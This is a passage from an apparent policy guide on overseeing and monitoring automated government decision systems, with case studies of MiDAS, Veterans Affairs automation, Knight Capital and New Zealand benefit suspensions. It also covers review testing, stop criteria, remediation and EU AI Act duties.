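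Reviewers can also lose the skill they need. Green, drawing on Lisanne Bainbridge's 1983 work on the "ironies of automation", notes that institutions usually automate a task because the machine does some of it better than people, then ask the same people to supervise the machine. Judging whether an output is right can be harder than doing the task, and the supervisors get less practice at the task. Language models may add a false sense of competence. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) cites recent research on office work in which people who received fluent help felt they understood a great deal but had learned the least. An institution can't tell from either finding how fast its own caseworkers will lose their skills. It can slow the loss by having reviewers decide some cases each week without the system, and track it by comparing those decisions with an expert's.

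### MiDAS, with and without people

From October 2013 to August 2015, MiDAS, the Michigan unemployment agency's fraud-detection software, could accuse and punish people without any human involvement. The US District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan's *Opinion and Order Denying Motions* describes how it worked:

1. MiDAS compared the wages that employers reported with a person's benefit claims. If they did not match, it sent the person a questionnaire.
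2. If the person did not reply within 10 days, or 14 days by post, it recorded that they had deliberately misled the agency.
3. If the person did reply, certain multiple-choice answers led to the same result, even if the person said that the mistake was unintentional.
4. MiDAS then demanded the money back with a penalty of two to four times the sum. If the person did not pay, the agency could take it from their tax refunds and wages.

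Fraud requires intent, which the software had no way to establish. The agency had written the rules and a supplier, FAST Enterprises, had coded them, so the fault was in the specification, not the code. Failure to answer a questionnaire was also poor evidence of fraud. MiDAS reviewed claims going back six years, and it sent some questionnaires to online accounts that people had stopped using and failed to send others at all, according to an earlier opinion of the US District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan. Patti Jo Cahoo, who no longer received benefits, did not answer a questionnaire posted to her account in 2014. A year later the agency charged her $7,095 for overpaid benefits, plus a $28,380 penalty.

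The best-known figure about MiDAS, that 93% of its fraud findings were wrong, comes from the first batch the state reviewed, in which it reversed 20,965 of 22,427 findings (Michigan Building Trades, 2017). *Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases* (State of Michigan, 2017) gives the results for all findings that people had not appealed.

| Fraud findings reviewed | Number | Share reversed |
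|---|---|---|
| Fully automated, first batch | 22,427 | 93% |
| Fully automated, all | 40,195 | 85% |
| Begun by the software, then referred to an investigator | 22,589 | 44% |

According to the agency, most of the people it cleared had received money they were not entitled to, but had not intended to commit fraud. The reversals therefore measure false accusations of fraud, not mistaken findings of overpayment. The agency also reviewed its own work, which is some reason to suspect the true error rates were higher.

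The error rate in the table is about half as high for cases with human involvement. That involvement may have helped, but the cases that went to investigators may also have differed from the rest. A 44% error rate is still terrible for accusations of fraud. One reason it was so high is that staff could make fraud findings using the same decision rules as the software, and a person who applies a faulty rule to the same data will repeat its error. In an interim report on the cases with staff involvement, the State of Michigan (2017) traced 72% of the reversals to averaged quarterly wages, much the same method as Robodebt's. Staff may also have lacked information. GovTech's *Michigan Integrated Data Automated System Experiences 93 Percent Error Rate* describes records, obtained by the Detroit Free Press, that point to a data-import fault that often left MiDAS without the facts it needed.

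The agency's consultant, CSG Government Solutions, had advised against full automation and suggested that the software recommend a decision for an examiner to review. But under its proposal, examiners would have needed a manager's approval only when they disagreed with the software. CSG also wanted the agency to change a culture in which staff hesitated to find fraud because the consequences seemed too harsh, though hesitant staff might have caught some of the errors.

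It was not always clear whether a person had reviewed a case at all. An agency witness testified that an examiner had made the fraud findings against one claimant, Kristen Mendyk. But the log showed "batch", MiDAS's mark for an automatic step, beside changes made within seconds of each other between 8 p.m. and 1 a.m. Mendyk later admitted the fraud in an agreement with the agency, so her case is not evidence of how accurate MiDAS was. An institution can check its own logs for approvals made too quickly for anyone to have read the file.

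The agency switched off automatic fraud findings in August 2015. Under a later court settlement it suspended collection and reviewed its past findings, and by August 2017 it was refunding more than $20.8 million. The refunds did not undo all the harm. *Case Over the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's Faulty Automated System Finally Settled* (Carr, 2024) describes people who had lost their homes or gone bankrupt, and some who were still failing credit checks. In January 2024 a court approved a class action settlement that gave about 3,000 people a further $20 million (Michigan Attorney General, *Class Action Settlement Approved by Court of Claims*, 2024). The State of Michigan (2022) acknowledged that a 2019 Supreme Court ruling had reduced the number who could claim. In 2023 an appeals court ruled for the agency's supervisors in Cahoo's separate federal lawsuit because the claimants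 had not shown that the procedures broke clearly established law (Justia, *Patti Cahoo v. SAS Institute, Inc*, 2023).

Michigan has since banned fraud findings based solely on discrepancies that a computer has found. Green considers this type of rule the weakest, and the 44% error rate supports him. Involving an investigator would be enough to comply, even if the investigator applied the same bad rule.

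### Overrides need checking too

Staff who can reject an output will sometimes be wrong to do so. The US Department of Veterans Affairs pays disability compensation to almost six million people. Its claims staff use rule-based software that calculates disability ratings and start dates and warns of possible mistakes, and they can override both the calculations and the warnings. *Review of VBA's Process for System Overrides* (2026), by the department's inspector general, estimates that they did so 50,800 times between April and September 2024.

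About 24,100 of these overrides concerned ratings, start dates or an allowance for housebound veterans. The inspectors examined a sample of 46 and found that all were warranted. Staff needed to be able to override the system, since the inspector general had earlier found that the start-date calculator produced wrong dates.

In the other 26,600 overrides, staff dismissed warnings about unnecessary medical re-examinations or about counting the same symptom twice. The inspectors estimated that 5,200 of these overrides were wrong, and that another 4,700 were right but staff had not given a valid reason. In one case, a claims processor counted a veteran's foot pain towards both flat feet and an inflamed heel, which led to an overpayment of about $3,700. In another, an unnecessary re-examination kept a veteran on a 100% disability rating that should have fallen to 10%, at a cost of about $16,000.

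Overall, about 10% of the overrides were wrong. Banning overrides would have prevented these errors but also blocked the 90% that were correct. A better remedy was to review overrides and tell staff about their mistakes. The department required its quality teams to do this from 2018, but removed the procedures in 2019 and the duty in 2020. Listing the overrides was laborious, and most had turned out to be correct. One regional office had more than 15,000 overrides waiting for review, some offices' backlogs dated from 2017, and some employees did not know that the review tools existed. Without feedback, some staff assumed that their overrides were accurate.

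The department had also never written down what counts as a valid reason for an override. Its own analysis found only about 64% of the rating overrides it examined to be accurate, whereas the inspectors found all 24 in their sample warranted. This difference is very unlikely to be due to chance. The two reviews probably used different standards or looked at different kinds of cases, and the lack of a written definition may help explain the conflict. The department has accepted all five of the inspector general's recommendations, including written guidance and individual feedback, and aims to finish a new tool for monitoring overrides by the end of 2026.

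The inspectors looked only at overrides, so their report cannot show how often staff wrongly obeyed a warning or accepted a bad calculation. An institution that checks only overrides will miss automation bias, and its staff will learn that agreeing with the system is the safe choice. Institutions should have experts examine random samples of accepted and overridden outputs.

### What reviewers need

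Reviewers need enough time to check each case. Suppose a system flags 1,000 cases a day and an institution has two reviewers, who each spend seven hours on them:

2 × 7 × 3,600 seconds ÷ 1,000 cases = about 50 seconds a case

A reviewer can read a summary in 50 seconds, but not compare payslips with a claim. If a proper check takes 15 minutes, the two reviewers can handle 56 cases a day, and 1,000 cases a day would take about 36 reviewers. An institution that cannot hire that many can raise the threshold so that the system flags fewer cases, or let cases wait. Waiting is safe only if nobody loses money or a service in the meantime. The institution should run a trial to measure how long a proper check takes, because a manager's estimate will tend to fit the number of staff available.

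Reviewers also need information that did not come from the system, such as the original documents or a phone call with the applicant. The system's own explanation cannot replace this evidence. *Trusting the Tool* cites research in which explanations reduced over-reliance when checking the output was easier than doing the task. A link to the payslip behind an income figure would probably make checking that easy, while a list of weighted factors probably would not.

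Recording a provisional decision before seeing the system's output often helps reviewers. Green and *Trusting the Tool* both cite studies in which this improved people's use of an algorithm's advice. But it takes about as long as deciding the case without the system, so an institution that does it for every case may save no time. The institution could reserve this method for the decisions that would do the most harm if wrong, and for a random sample of the rest.

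A reviewer must be able to stop an output from taking effect, and disagreeing should take no more effort than agreeing. Some institutions, including Allegheny County, require a written reason and a supervisor's approval for each override. The Veterans Affairs report shows why managers want such controls, but applying them only to overrides pushes staff towards accepting the output. It is fairer to ask for a short reason in both cases, such as the document that confirms or contradicts the output, and leave the checking to the random samples. Managers should not set a target for how often reviewers agree with the system, or count overrides against anyone's productivity.

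Finally, reviewers need to learn how their decisions turned out. If a tribunal reverses a decision or an expert finds an error in a sample, the institution should tell the reviewer within weeks and show them the evidence they missed. If several reviewers miss the same thing, the institution should first look for a fault in the screen or the instructions.

### Testing reviewers with inserted errors

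An institution can test whether reviewers catch errors by inserting known errors into their work and counting how many they catch. The share of outputs that reviewers override does not show this, because reviewers of an excellent system should rarely disagree with it, and careless reviewers can disagree often and at random. Some official guidance nonetheless treats a low share as a sign of rubber-stamping.

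To test its reviewers, the institution starts with past cases for which experts have already established the right answer. It attaches wrong outputs of the kinds seen in the shadow run, changes names and dates so the cases look current, and mixes a few into each week's work. Errors should remain rare, because people who expect one in every fifth case will look harder than they normally do. Reviewers should know that the institution runs these tests, but not which cases are tests. The payment and mail systems have to block any decision on a test case so that no real person receives a letter about it.

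Suppose reviewers catch 45 of 60 inserted errors, or 75%. With a sample this small, their true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 63% to 84%. The average can also hide a type of error that reviewers often miss. Perhaps they caught 19 of 20 typing errors and 17 of 20 misapplied rules, but only 9 of 20 errors caused by a missing document. If missing documents are the system's most common problem, as faulty data may have been for MiDAS, reviewers will catch far fewer than 75% of its real errors.

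The institution also has to know how often reviewers change a correct output to a wrong one, which it can estimate from the experts' random samples. The table uses invented figures for a system that gets 500 of 10,000 cases wrong.

| Review | Errors corrected | New errors | Errors remaining |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | 500 |
| Catches 75% of errors, spoils 1% of right outputs | 375 | 95 | 220 |
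| Catches 30% of errors, spoils 1% of right outputs | 150 | 95 | 445 |
| Catches 75% of errors, spoils 4% of right outputs | 375 | 380 | 505 |

In the last row, reviewers catch three-quarters of the errors and still leave the institution slightly worse off than it would be without review. The cause is again the base rate, because the system produces 19 right outputs for every wrong one. The total also gives all errors equal weight. An institution may accept some extra overpayments if review prevents wrongful refusals, but it should count the two separately and make that choice openly.

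The test should begin during the shadow run, with the caseload reviewers will face after launch, and continue as long as the system is in use, because reviewers who check everything carefully in the first month may trust the system more by the sixth. An institution that wants a language model to do the reviewing should give it the same test. *Trusting the Tool* examines whether models that look for security flaws in software rely too much on another program's assurances.

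### When to automate less

If reviewers keep missing one type of error, the institution can have staff decide those cases without the system. It can also automate only the parts that are easy to check. MiDAS could have listed mismatched wages for an officer, who would then contact the employer and the claimant before anyone mentioned fraud. A benefits office might let software approve straightforward applications in full and leave every refusal to a person. It would still have to audit the approvals, because overpaid claimants may later have to repay the money.

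Reviewing every case makes little sense if the system is accurate, its errors are minor and easy to reverse, and reviewers introduce about as many errors as they correct. Where the law allows, the institution can then let the system decide and have experts audit a random sample, which gives them time to examine each sampled case properly. People affected by a decision must still be able to reach someone who can change it.

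Green argues that if officials would not trust an algorithm without many overrides, they should improve it or stop using it. This is right for a system like MiDAS, which lacked the most important fact, but too strict for a tool like the Veterans Affairs software, where staff use overrides to handle circumstances the rules do not cover. The institution should judge whether the system and its reviewers together make fewer harmful errors than the present process, at a cost it can afford. If they do not, and no narrower version would, it should keep the present process.

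A system that met the error limits without any help from reviewers can launch with lighter review. If the institution needs reviewers to bring the errors below the limit, any of these results should halt deployment:

- In the test with inserted errors, reviewers catch fewer than the limit requires, either overall or for one serious type of error.
- The errors that remain after review, including those that reviewers introduce, exceed the limit.
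- At the expected number of cases, reviewers would have less time for each than a proper check took in the trial.
- Reviewers see only the data that the system used, or apply the same rules to it.
- Reviewers cannot stop an output before it harms someone, or need permission to disagree but not to agree.
- Nobody has the time and the duty to check samples of accepted and overridden outputs and report the mistakes to the reviewers.

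## Launching, monitoring, stopping and repairing

Before launch, an institution has to decide how it will notice that an automated system is going wrong, who will stop it, how the work will continue without it, and how to correct the decisions it has already made. These arrangements are hard to improvise during a failure. In August 2012, the stockbroking firm Knight Capital tried to do so for 45 minutes and lost more than $460 million.

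### Knight Capital's 45 minutes

Knight accounted for about 10% of trading in US-listed shares. One of its systems, SMARS, split customers' orders into smaller ones and sent them to exchanges. In July 2012 Knight installed new code in SMARS for a New York Stock Exchange programme due to start on 1 August. The US markets regulator, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), later found that a technician had forgotten to copy the new code to one of the eight SMARS servers, and that nobody had checked his work (*Order Instituting Administrative and Cease-and-Desist Proceedings*, 2013).

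That server still held an old function called Power Peg, which Knight had stopped using in 2003. Power Peg originally counted the shares traded and stopped once it had filled the customer's order. In 2005 Knight moved the counting function to another part of the software and did not test Power Peg again. The new code reused the marker that had once switched Power Peg on, so when orders for the new programme reached the eighth server, they started Power Peg, which no longer stopped when an order was filled. Knight made 4 million trades in 154 stocks from 212 customer orders.

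Senior staff saw an unusually large position building up as soon as the market opened. But their monitoring tool raised no alarms, did not display the limits and fell behind when trading was heavy. One account where positions were accumulating had a $2 million limit, but nothing connected that limit to the system sending the orders. Knight also had no guidance on when to disconnect a faulty system from the market, so its technicians looked for the cause while the orders kept going out. They removed the new code from the seven servers that were working correctly, and Power Peg started on those as well.

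Knight had received warnings. From about 8 a.m. that day, an internal system sent staff 97 emails that mentioned SMARS and the error "Power Peg disabled". The firm had not designed these messages as alerts, and nobody acted on them before trading opened at 9:30. The previous October, Knight had lost nearly $7.5 million when one of its trading desks used test data in the live market. It fixed the system involved without asking whether its other systems could also send bad orders.

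Knight agreed to pay $12 million to settle the case without admitting or denying the findings (SEC, 2013). The controls the SEC found missing would also be useful outside finance. The table applies them to a benefits office.

| What Knight lacked | Equivalent in a benefits office |
|---|---|
| A second person to check the installation | Someone confirms that every server and branch runs the version the office tested |
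| A new test of old code after a change | Staff delete rules they no longer use, or retest them |
| A comparison of outgoing orders with incoming ones | The office compares each day's payments, refusals and letters with the cases it received |
| A limit that stops orders automatically | The system halts if it is about to suspend more payments in a day than the office has allowed |
| Error messages that somebody had to act on | A named employee reads them before the day's decisions take effect |
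| Guidance on when to disconnect | The duty manager stops the system first and looks for the cause afterwards |

A benefits office needs these controls at least as much as a trading firm does, because the office's errors cost claimants money and may not show in its own accounts for years. Knight, by contrast, bore most of the cost of its error and could see it within minutes.

### Releasing the system in stages

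A staged release limits harm only if the system handles real cases at each stage and people check the results before the next one. Knight installed its new code on a few servers a day from 27 July, but the stock exchange's programme did not begin until 1 August. The code had therefore presumably handled no real orders under that programme before every server began receiving them at once.

An institution might let the system decide 5% of cases at first, then 25%, then all of them. It should choose the cases at random, so that staff can compare the system's results with their own on similar cases. Starting with a single office may be easier to organise, but that office may have unusual cases or unusually good staff.

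Each stage has to last long enough for its consequences to appear. If people have a month to answer a letter and staff need another month to deal with the answers, the institution will learn little about wrongful suspensions from a two-week stage. The institution should write down which results would allow the next stage to begin, because otherwise it is likely to begin that stage on the scheduled date whatever the results.

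### Setting stop criteria

A stop criterion has to allow for chance variation in the cases that staff check. Suppose an office accepts harmful errors in up to 2% of decisions, and staff check 200 random decisions a week. If the true error rate is 2%, they will find an average of four errors a week. The office could stop the system whenever they find ten or more in a week. Each week, it would then have a less than 1% chance of stopping a system that is within the limit, and about a 96% chance of stopping one whose error rate has risen to 8%.

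But the same rule would catch a rise to 4%, twice the limit, in only about 28% of weeks. The office therefore also needs a rule based on a running total. Over eight weeks, staff would expect 32 errors at the permitted rate and 64 at 4%, a difference much easier to distinguish from chance.

Other criteria can use figures that are available before decisions have been checked. The office could stop the system if it suspends twice as many payments as in the same week last year, if a data delivery fails, or if replies have waited so long that people will soon lose money. For rule-based software, one clearly unlawful result is enough reason to suspend the rule that produced it.

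A named person must have the power to suspend the system, with a deputy for nights and holidays. This person should not need the supplier's agreement or have to prove what caused the problem. Their own targets should not depend on the system's savings, because an official who has promised ministers a certain saving will find it harder to stop the system meant to produce it.

The institution also has to define what stopping the system means. Switching off a benefits system could leave all its recipients without money. It is usually safer to keep paying people the last correct amount, hold back new refusals and letters, and pause debt collection. Staff should rehearse this before launch and time how long it takes for all output to stop. They should also rehearse restoring the previous version of the software, because doing so at Knight Capital made the problem worse.

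### A manual fallback

Staff need to be able to continue the work while the system is off. If the system normally decides 2,000 cases a day and staff can decide 500 by hand, 15,000 cases will be waiting after ten working days. The institution can hire more people, and it can decide beforehand which cases staff will take first and who will receive a provisional payment. Staff also need access to case records during an outage and enough practice at deciding cases by hand. Working without the system for one day every few months would show whether they can still do so.

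An institution needs spare staff even when its software works as planned, because people reply to its letters, report changes and dispute its decisions. In 2026, New Zealand's government underestimated how much work these responses would create.

### New Zealand's benefit suspensions

In March 2026 New Zealand's Ministry of Social Development (MSD) began yearly checks on about 330,000 people who receive certain benefits. Recipients must confirm their circumstances on a form, and MSD suspends their payments if they do not return it in time. Thousands of people wrongly lost money, for two separate reasons set out in MSD's *Findings of review into suspension of some payments* (2026).

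The first was a gap in the law. Pensioners receive a Winter Energy Payment to help with heating, and the government never intended it to depend on the form. But the new law omitted the clause that should have protected it. If a pensioner did not complete the check for another payment, such as a disability allowance, the winter payment could stop too. This affected 16,270 people. Otago Daily Times' *Thousands of pensioners miss out on Winter Energy Payment due to error* reports that the prime minister at first blamed an IT problem, while the responsible minister blamed an omission in the policy and the law. The ministry's findings support the responsible minister's explanation.

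The second was a backlog. MSD had expected about a third of the people who replied to report a change in their circumstances, but around 80% did, so staff had nearly two and a half times as many changes to process as expected for the same number of replies. Fewer people than expected used the online form, about 46% according to News Wire's *Winter energy payment error was raised inside MSD in April* (2026), an article written by AI. A fault in the ministry's email alerts created more work. Staff could not process some forms before the deadline, so payments stopped for people who had done everything the ministry asked.

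The backlog led to suspensions for 2,460 people on a main benefit, with average arrears of NZ$390, and for 11,990 people on supplementary payments, with average arrears of NZ$140. Some got their benefit back before the next payment was due and so lost nothing. Adding these figures to those for the gap in the law would count some people twice. One of them was Tom Evison, aged 84, who had handed in his documents a week early. His disability allowance stopped because of the backlog, and his winter payment because of the gap in the law. His fortnightly payment was about NZ$200 short until MSD paid him back the following week, according to the Otago Daily Times article *Pensioner left distressed after double MSD botch-up*.

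Automation probably determined who suffered from the backlog, though it did not cause the gap in the law or the bad forecast. Under MSD's 2025 design for the checks, payment would stop automatically at the review date if the person did not respond, but staff would have to handle any reported change. When staff fell behind, the automatic suspensions continued on schedule. If every suspension had needed staff approval, the backlog would have delayed suspensions instead of payments. MSD would then have kept paying some people who no longer qualified, which would have cost public money but not left anyone short of food.

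A less expensive control would have been to record each form when it arrived and delay the suspension until somebody had read it. In a June 2025 letter, before the new law took effect, MSD (2025) said it had no system for tracking whether people had returned their forms. If this was still true in 2026, the software could not distinguish people who had not replied from people whose replies were waiting to be read.

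Opposition politicians blamed different parts of the process. Ricardo Menéndez March of the Green Party criticised an algorithmic system that sent notices without enough people to handle the replies, the Otago Daily Times reported. Labour's *Luxon and Upston need to apologise to Kiwis* (2026) blamed rushed law-making and up to 700 job cuts at the ministry. MSD's published summary attributes the backlog to the forecast and does not mention the job cuts, so it does not show how much they contributed.

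MSD also took months to act on a warning. The yearly checks had been running since March, but they could not stop any winter payments until the season's payments began on 28 April. A member of staff raised the winter payment problem two days later, but senior leaders did not learn its full extent until 13 August, according to Waatea News' *MSD Knew Within Two Days*. News Wire reports that staff and clients kept asking about the problem, and each time the ministry replied that the system was working as the law required. The reply was accurate, but it did not address whether the law was doing what the government had intended.

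In August the prime minister and the responsible minister wrongly assured Parliament that the checks had not cut anyone's main benefits. According to the Otago Daily Times' *People missed out on benefit payments after second MSD error*, the ministry could not say how many people had lost payments because the information was in individual client files. The ministry could have noticed the problem earlier by tracking two simple figures: the number of unread forms close to their deadline and the share of suspensions that staff reversed within a few weeks.

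### Checking both the result and the decision

After launch, people should check a random sample of the system's decisions against the original documents, including decisions that nobody has disputed. For each one, they need to ask whether the result was right and whether the decision was lawful. The result is right if the person receives what they are entitled to, but the decision is lawful only if the institution has also met its legal duties in making and explaining it.

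The US Department of Veterans Affairs checked the results of its automated death benefits more thoroughly than their lawfulness. When a veteran dies of an injury or illness linked to military service, the department pays the surviving spouse, children or parents a monthly benefit. Software can read the application and the death certificate, apply fixed rules, authorise the payment and write the letter without human involvement. It passes any claim it cannot grant to staff, so it never refuses a claim itself.

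The VA inspector general's *Review of Automated Decisions for Veterans’ Service-Connected Death Claims* (2026) examined 160 of about 8,100 claims that the software had granted between September 2023 and August 2024. The evidence supported most of the grants, but the inspectors estimated that at least 8,000 of the decisions or their letters had a legal or procedural deficiency.

US law requires the department to summarise the evidence behind a decision and state any findings in the claimant's favour, even if it grants the claim. Most of the automated decisions listed only the death certificate as evidence. At least 7,000 notices left out the favourable findings, and a section headed "Findings of Facts" typically referred the reader to a general description of the law. Favourable findings bind later officials unless there was a clear error, so a widow who does not know that the department accepted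 the link between her husband's death and his service may not know that she can rely on this if an official questions her benefit years later.

Other deficiencies were minor. About 6,500 decisions had an internal summary sheet that listed information in the wrong order. Nearly all the decisions gave a short explanation where the department's manual required a long one, but staff who decided claims by hand often did the same. The department dropped that requirement in March 2025, after the inspectors raised the issue. So the figure of 8,000 does not mean that 8,000 families suffered serious harm.

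The inspectors counted improper payments separately and found nine in their sample. In some cases the software had granted a benefit for a death unrelated to military service or had not verified that the claimant was eligible. In others it had set the wrong start date or had not paid a supplement for a surviving spouse who needed a carer. The inspectors reported cautious lower limits, estimating that at least 2% of decisions led to improper payments totalling at least $2.7 million. Their central estimates were 418 decisions, or about 5%, and $6.7 million, but these are uncertain because they rest on only nine cases. The sums include underpayments as well as overpayments.

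### The weaker checklist

The department reviewed the quality of its automated decisions, but with a different checklist from the one it used for staff decisions. Reviewers of automated claims checked whether the software had read the data correctly, followed its own rules and been right to grant the benefit. They did not check whether the letter contained everything the law required, so a letter with no favourable findings could pass.

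An analyst had reported part of the problem in April 2020, around the time the department began automating these claims, noting that the decisions listed only the death certificate. The department closed the report that month without changing anything, because the letter would mention the application. The inspectors still found the problem in decisions from 2023 and 2024.

The department disputes parts of the review and maintains that its automated decisions meet all legal requirements. It argues that the law sets no minimum number of favourable findings and does not say whether they belong in the decision or in the letter. The findings did not usually appear in either, which weakens that argument. The inspectors also note that in May 2025 staff of the service that runs the automation had agreed with them about the missing findings.

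The department agreed to improve the checklist but objected to the suggestion that automated and manual claims need identical checklists. It argued that checklists for manual claims look for differences between people, which do not arise when software applies fixed rules. This is partly right, because reviewers do not need to check software for tiredness or carelessness. But if a standard letter lacks a required statement, every letter based on it will too, so reviewers have to compare the standard letter with the law. The inspectors replied that they had asked for equal scrutiny, not identical checklists.

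The department also questioned how the inspectors had concluded that claims involving high blood pressure were more prone to error. The inspectors replied that they had not concluded this. They had sampled more of these claims because early tests suggested a higher risk.

When the inspectors looked at 20 more decisions from September and October 2025, they found similar errors. The inspector general had closed its recommendation on the checklist by 8 July 2026, but its recommendation on correcting the decisions and letters was still open in late August, according to VA OIG's page on the review. The department had set itself a deadline of 31 October for the corrections.

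A monitoring sample should cover each part of a decision, as an earlier review of the department's automated burial claims shows. VA OIG's *Delays in Pension Automation Updates* reports that the software processed 90% of burial allowances and 95% of plot allowances correctly, but mishandled an estimated 79% of transport claims because it lacked the rules for them. About 2,000 claims were underpaid by a total of roughly $1.9 million. Reviewers who checked only the main allowance would have missed nearly all of this.

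### Notice, reasons and appeal

People have a right to know what an institution has decided about them and why, and to challenge the decision. Their challenges also help the institution find errors, because they know things that its records do not contain, such as when they handed in a form. The letter therefore has to state the decision, the facts and the rule behind it, and how to dispute it. For example, someone who started a job in April can see the error in "We counted A$1,000 a fortnight from this employer between January and June", but would find "Your income was too high" hard to check.

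The letter should also say whether software made the decision. Work and Income, MSD's benefits service, promises on its page *Modernising our processes* to tell clients this and to have a person do every review they request. Some of the automated letters about burial claims in the United States contained no decision on transport, so families may not have realised there was anything to appeal.

In August 2024, a federal judge ruled in *A.M.C. v. Smith* that Tennessee had violated Medicaid law and the constitutional right to due process, which includes proper notice and a fair chance to be heard. The case concerned people who had lost coverage under the state's new eligibility system. The judge wrote that nobody entitled to Medicaid should need luck, perseverance and zealous lawyering to receive it. The ruling came more than four years after the families sued, so an institution that waits for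 a court to find its errors can keep repeating them for years.

Appeal figures understate errors because most people who receive a wrong decision never appeal. They may not understand the decision letter, assume the computer is right, or be too ill to argue. Suppose a system refuses 10,000 people and is wrong about 1,000 of them. If 100 of them appeal and 80 win, the institution reverses 0.8% of its refusals, although 10% were wrong.

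The success rate of appeals can instead overstate how many decisions are wrong, because people who appeal may have better cases than the rest. In New Zealand, sanctions on benefit recipients are changed for 84% of the people who contact the ministry about them, according to a statement quoted by the political reporter Jamie Ensor. This does not mean that 84% of all sanctions are wrong, and some of the changes may have been made because the person had since done what the ministry required. But the figure is reason enough to check a random sample of sanctions that nobody has questioned.

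Institutions should record the rule, data source and software version involved in each successful appeal. After three successful appeals against the same rule, they should search for other cases with the same error, even if each appeal looked like an isolated mistake. Staff also need a way to report a suspected fault directly to the person who can suspend the system. If an appeal could take months, the institution should keep paying anyone who would otherwise lose their home or go without food or medicine.

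### Finding and repaying everyone affected

An institution should work out before launch how it would find and correct every decision that a faulty rule affected, because finding them depends on records that the system must keep from its first day.

1. Suspend the rule, and pause any debts, penalties or refusals that rest on it.
2. Describe the fault precisely enough to search for it, for example "income from a job that began during the benefit period, in decisions made between 3 March and 20 August".
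3. List every case that matches. Include closed cases, people who have moved away and the estates of people who have died.
4. Recalculate each case with the corrected rule. Where the records lack the necessary facts, have staff check the file or contact the person.
5. Check a random sample of the cases that are not on the list, in case the description of the fault was too narrow.
6. Pay the arrears without waiting for an application, and explain in writing what went wrong.
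7. Trace the consequences elsewhere, such as penalties, reports to credit agencies and decisions by other public bodies that relied on the wrong result.

The fifth step can show that the search missed many people. Suppose a fault occurred during a period with 60,000 decisions, and the search produces a list of 4,000. Staff then check 300 of the other 56,000 and find three that the fault also affected. That rate of 1% suggests that about 560 people are missing from the list. When MSD looked again at its own case, its count of pensioners who had lost winter payments rose from 14,862 to 16,270.

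The New Zealand case also shows how much finding the people affected depends on records. MSD could identify most of those affected by the gap in the law within days of its leaders learning about the gap, but to count those affected by the backlog, staff had to go through 51,000 client files one by one. A record of when each form arrived and when staff processed it would have made much of that work unnecessary.

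MSD did not make people apply for their arrears. Work and Income's *Winter Energy Payment update* told them that the ministry had already corrected their payments and would contact them to explain what had happened. But MSD paid only what it owed. According to the ministry's review, as quoted by News Wire, the law does not authorise compensation for a wrongly suspended benefit. Arrears do not cover a late fee or the interest on a loan taken out to pay for heating. An institution should find out before launch whether it may pay such costs, and ask for the power to do so if it may not.

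A faulty rule may also have led the institution to overpay some people. The institution should decide whether it is lawful and fair to reclaim this money, particularly if the recipients could not have noticed the mistake, but people who are owed money should not have to wait for that decision. The institution should also publish how many people the fault affected and how many it has repaid, so that others can see whether the repair is complete. Compensation for Horizon's victims, an extreme case of delay, is still unfinished decades after the first false shortfalls.

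### Missing preparations that should delay the launch

The institution should not launch the system if any of these is true:

- Nobody has both the power and the duty to suspend it, or that person needs permission from the supplier.
- Staff have not rehearsed stopping it, or do not know what will happen to people's payments when they do.
- The institution does not collect the figures on which its stop criteria depend.
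- The first stage of the release is too short for wrong decisions to come to light.
- At the highest volume the institution expects, staff could not process replies and disputes in time, and people would lose money automatically as a result.
- Staff could not keep essential payments and services going by hand.
- The people who check the monitoring sample will not look at whether decisions and letters meet the legal requirements.
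- A person who receives a letter could not tell from it which facts to dispute, or how.
- The records could not produce a list of everyone whom a particular rule had affected.

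## What the law requires before deployment, and how such assessments have worked

Several governments require institutions to assess an automated system before using it, so a buyer has to find out which rules apply before planning its own tests. The rules differ in what they cover and how much evidence they require, but most leave the assessment to the institution that wants the system, and few give an outsider the power to block its use.

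| Rules | What the institution must do before use | Who checks | What happens if it does not comply |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, for high-risk systems | Appoint trained overseers; public bodies and some companies also assess the effects on fundamental rights | A national authority receives the rights assessment but does not approve it | Fines, although each member state decides whether public bodies can be fined |
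| Canada's directive, for federal departments | Complete and publish a scored questionnaire | Outside experts from Level II; senior officials or ministers from Level III | Internal government sanctions |
| US memoranda, for federal agencies | Test high-impact AI and write an impact assessment | Someone in the agency who did not help develop the system | The agency must stop using the system or obtain a waiver |
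| UK rules | Assess risky uses of personal data; central government also publishes a record of certain tools | The data protection regulator can investigate, but nobody has to approve the record | Fines under data protection law, but none for a missing record |

The EU and US requirements cover AI but exclude software that only follows rules written by people. Canada's requirements cover any technology that assists or replaces a decision-maker's judgement, including rule-based systems. Horizon, Robodebt and MiDAS all ran on rules written by people, so the EU and US requirements would probably not have applied to them.

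### The EU's duties and their delay

The EU AI Act, adopted in 2024, puts most duties on suppliers, but Article 26 puts some on institutions that use high-risk systems, for example to decide on benefits, jobs or school places. The institution must follow the supplier's instructions, assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and make sure that any input data it controls suit the system's purpose. It must also keep the logs under its control for at least six months, and suspend the system if it has reason to think that using it as instructed creates a serious risk.

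Article 27 also requires a fundamental rights impact assessment from public bodies, companies that provide public services, and companies that use AI to judge creditworthiness or to price life and health insurance. The institution must describe how and how often it will use the system, whom this will affect, what harm could result and who will oversee the system. It must also say what it will do if harm occurs, including how people can complain. It must send the result to a national authority but does not have to wait for approval. The institution does not have to measure the system's error rate on its own cases, so it could complete the assessment without doing any of the tests described earlier.

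A company that breaches Article 26 risks a fine of up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide turnover. As adopted, the Act does not include Article 27 among the duties that carry this fine, so the penalty for skipping the rights assessment depends on national law.

These duties do not apply yet. Most were due to start in August 2026, but in June the European Parliament and the Council adopted an amending law known as the AI Omnibus, as EPR's *European Parliament adopts AI Act Simplification Position* reports. The new dates are 2 December 2027 for systems that count as high-risk because of their use, such as those that decide on benefits, and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products, such as medical devices. In *6 ways the AI Omnibus weakens protections for persons with disabilities*, the European Disability Forum objects to the delay and to reduced powers for the authorities that protect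 fundamental rights. Institutions cannot wait until 2027 to assess their systems, because EU data protection law already requires an impact assessment before any use of personal data that is likely to put people's rights at high risk.

### Canada's scored questionnaire

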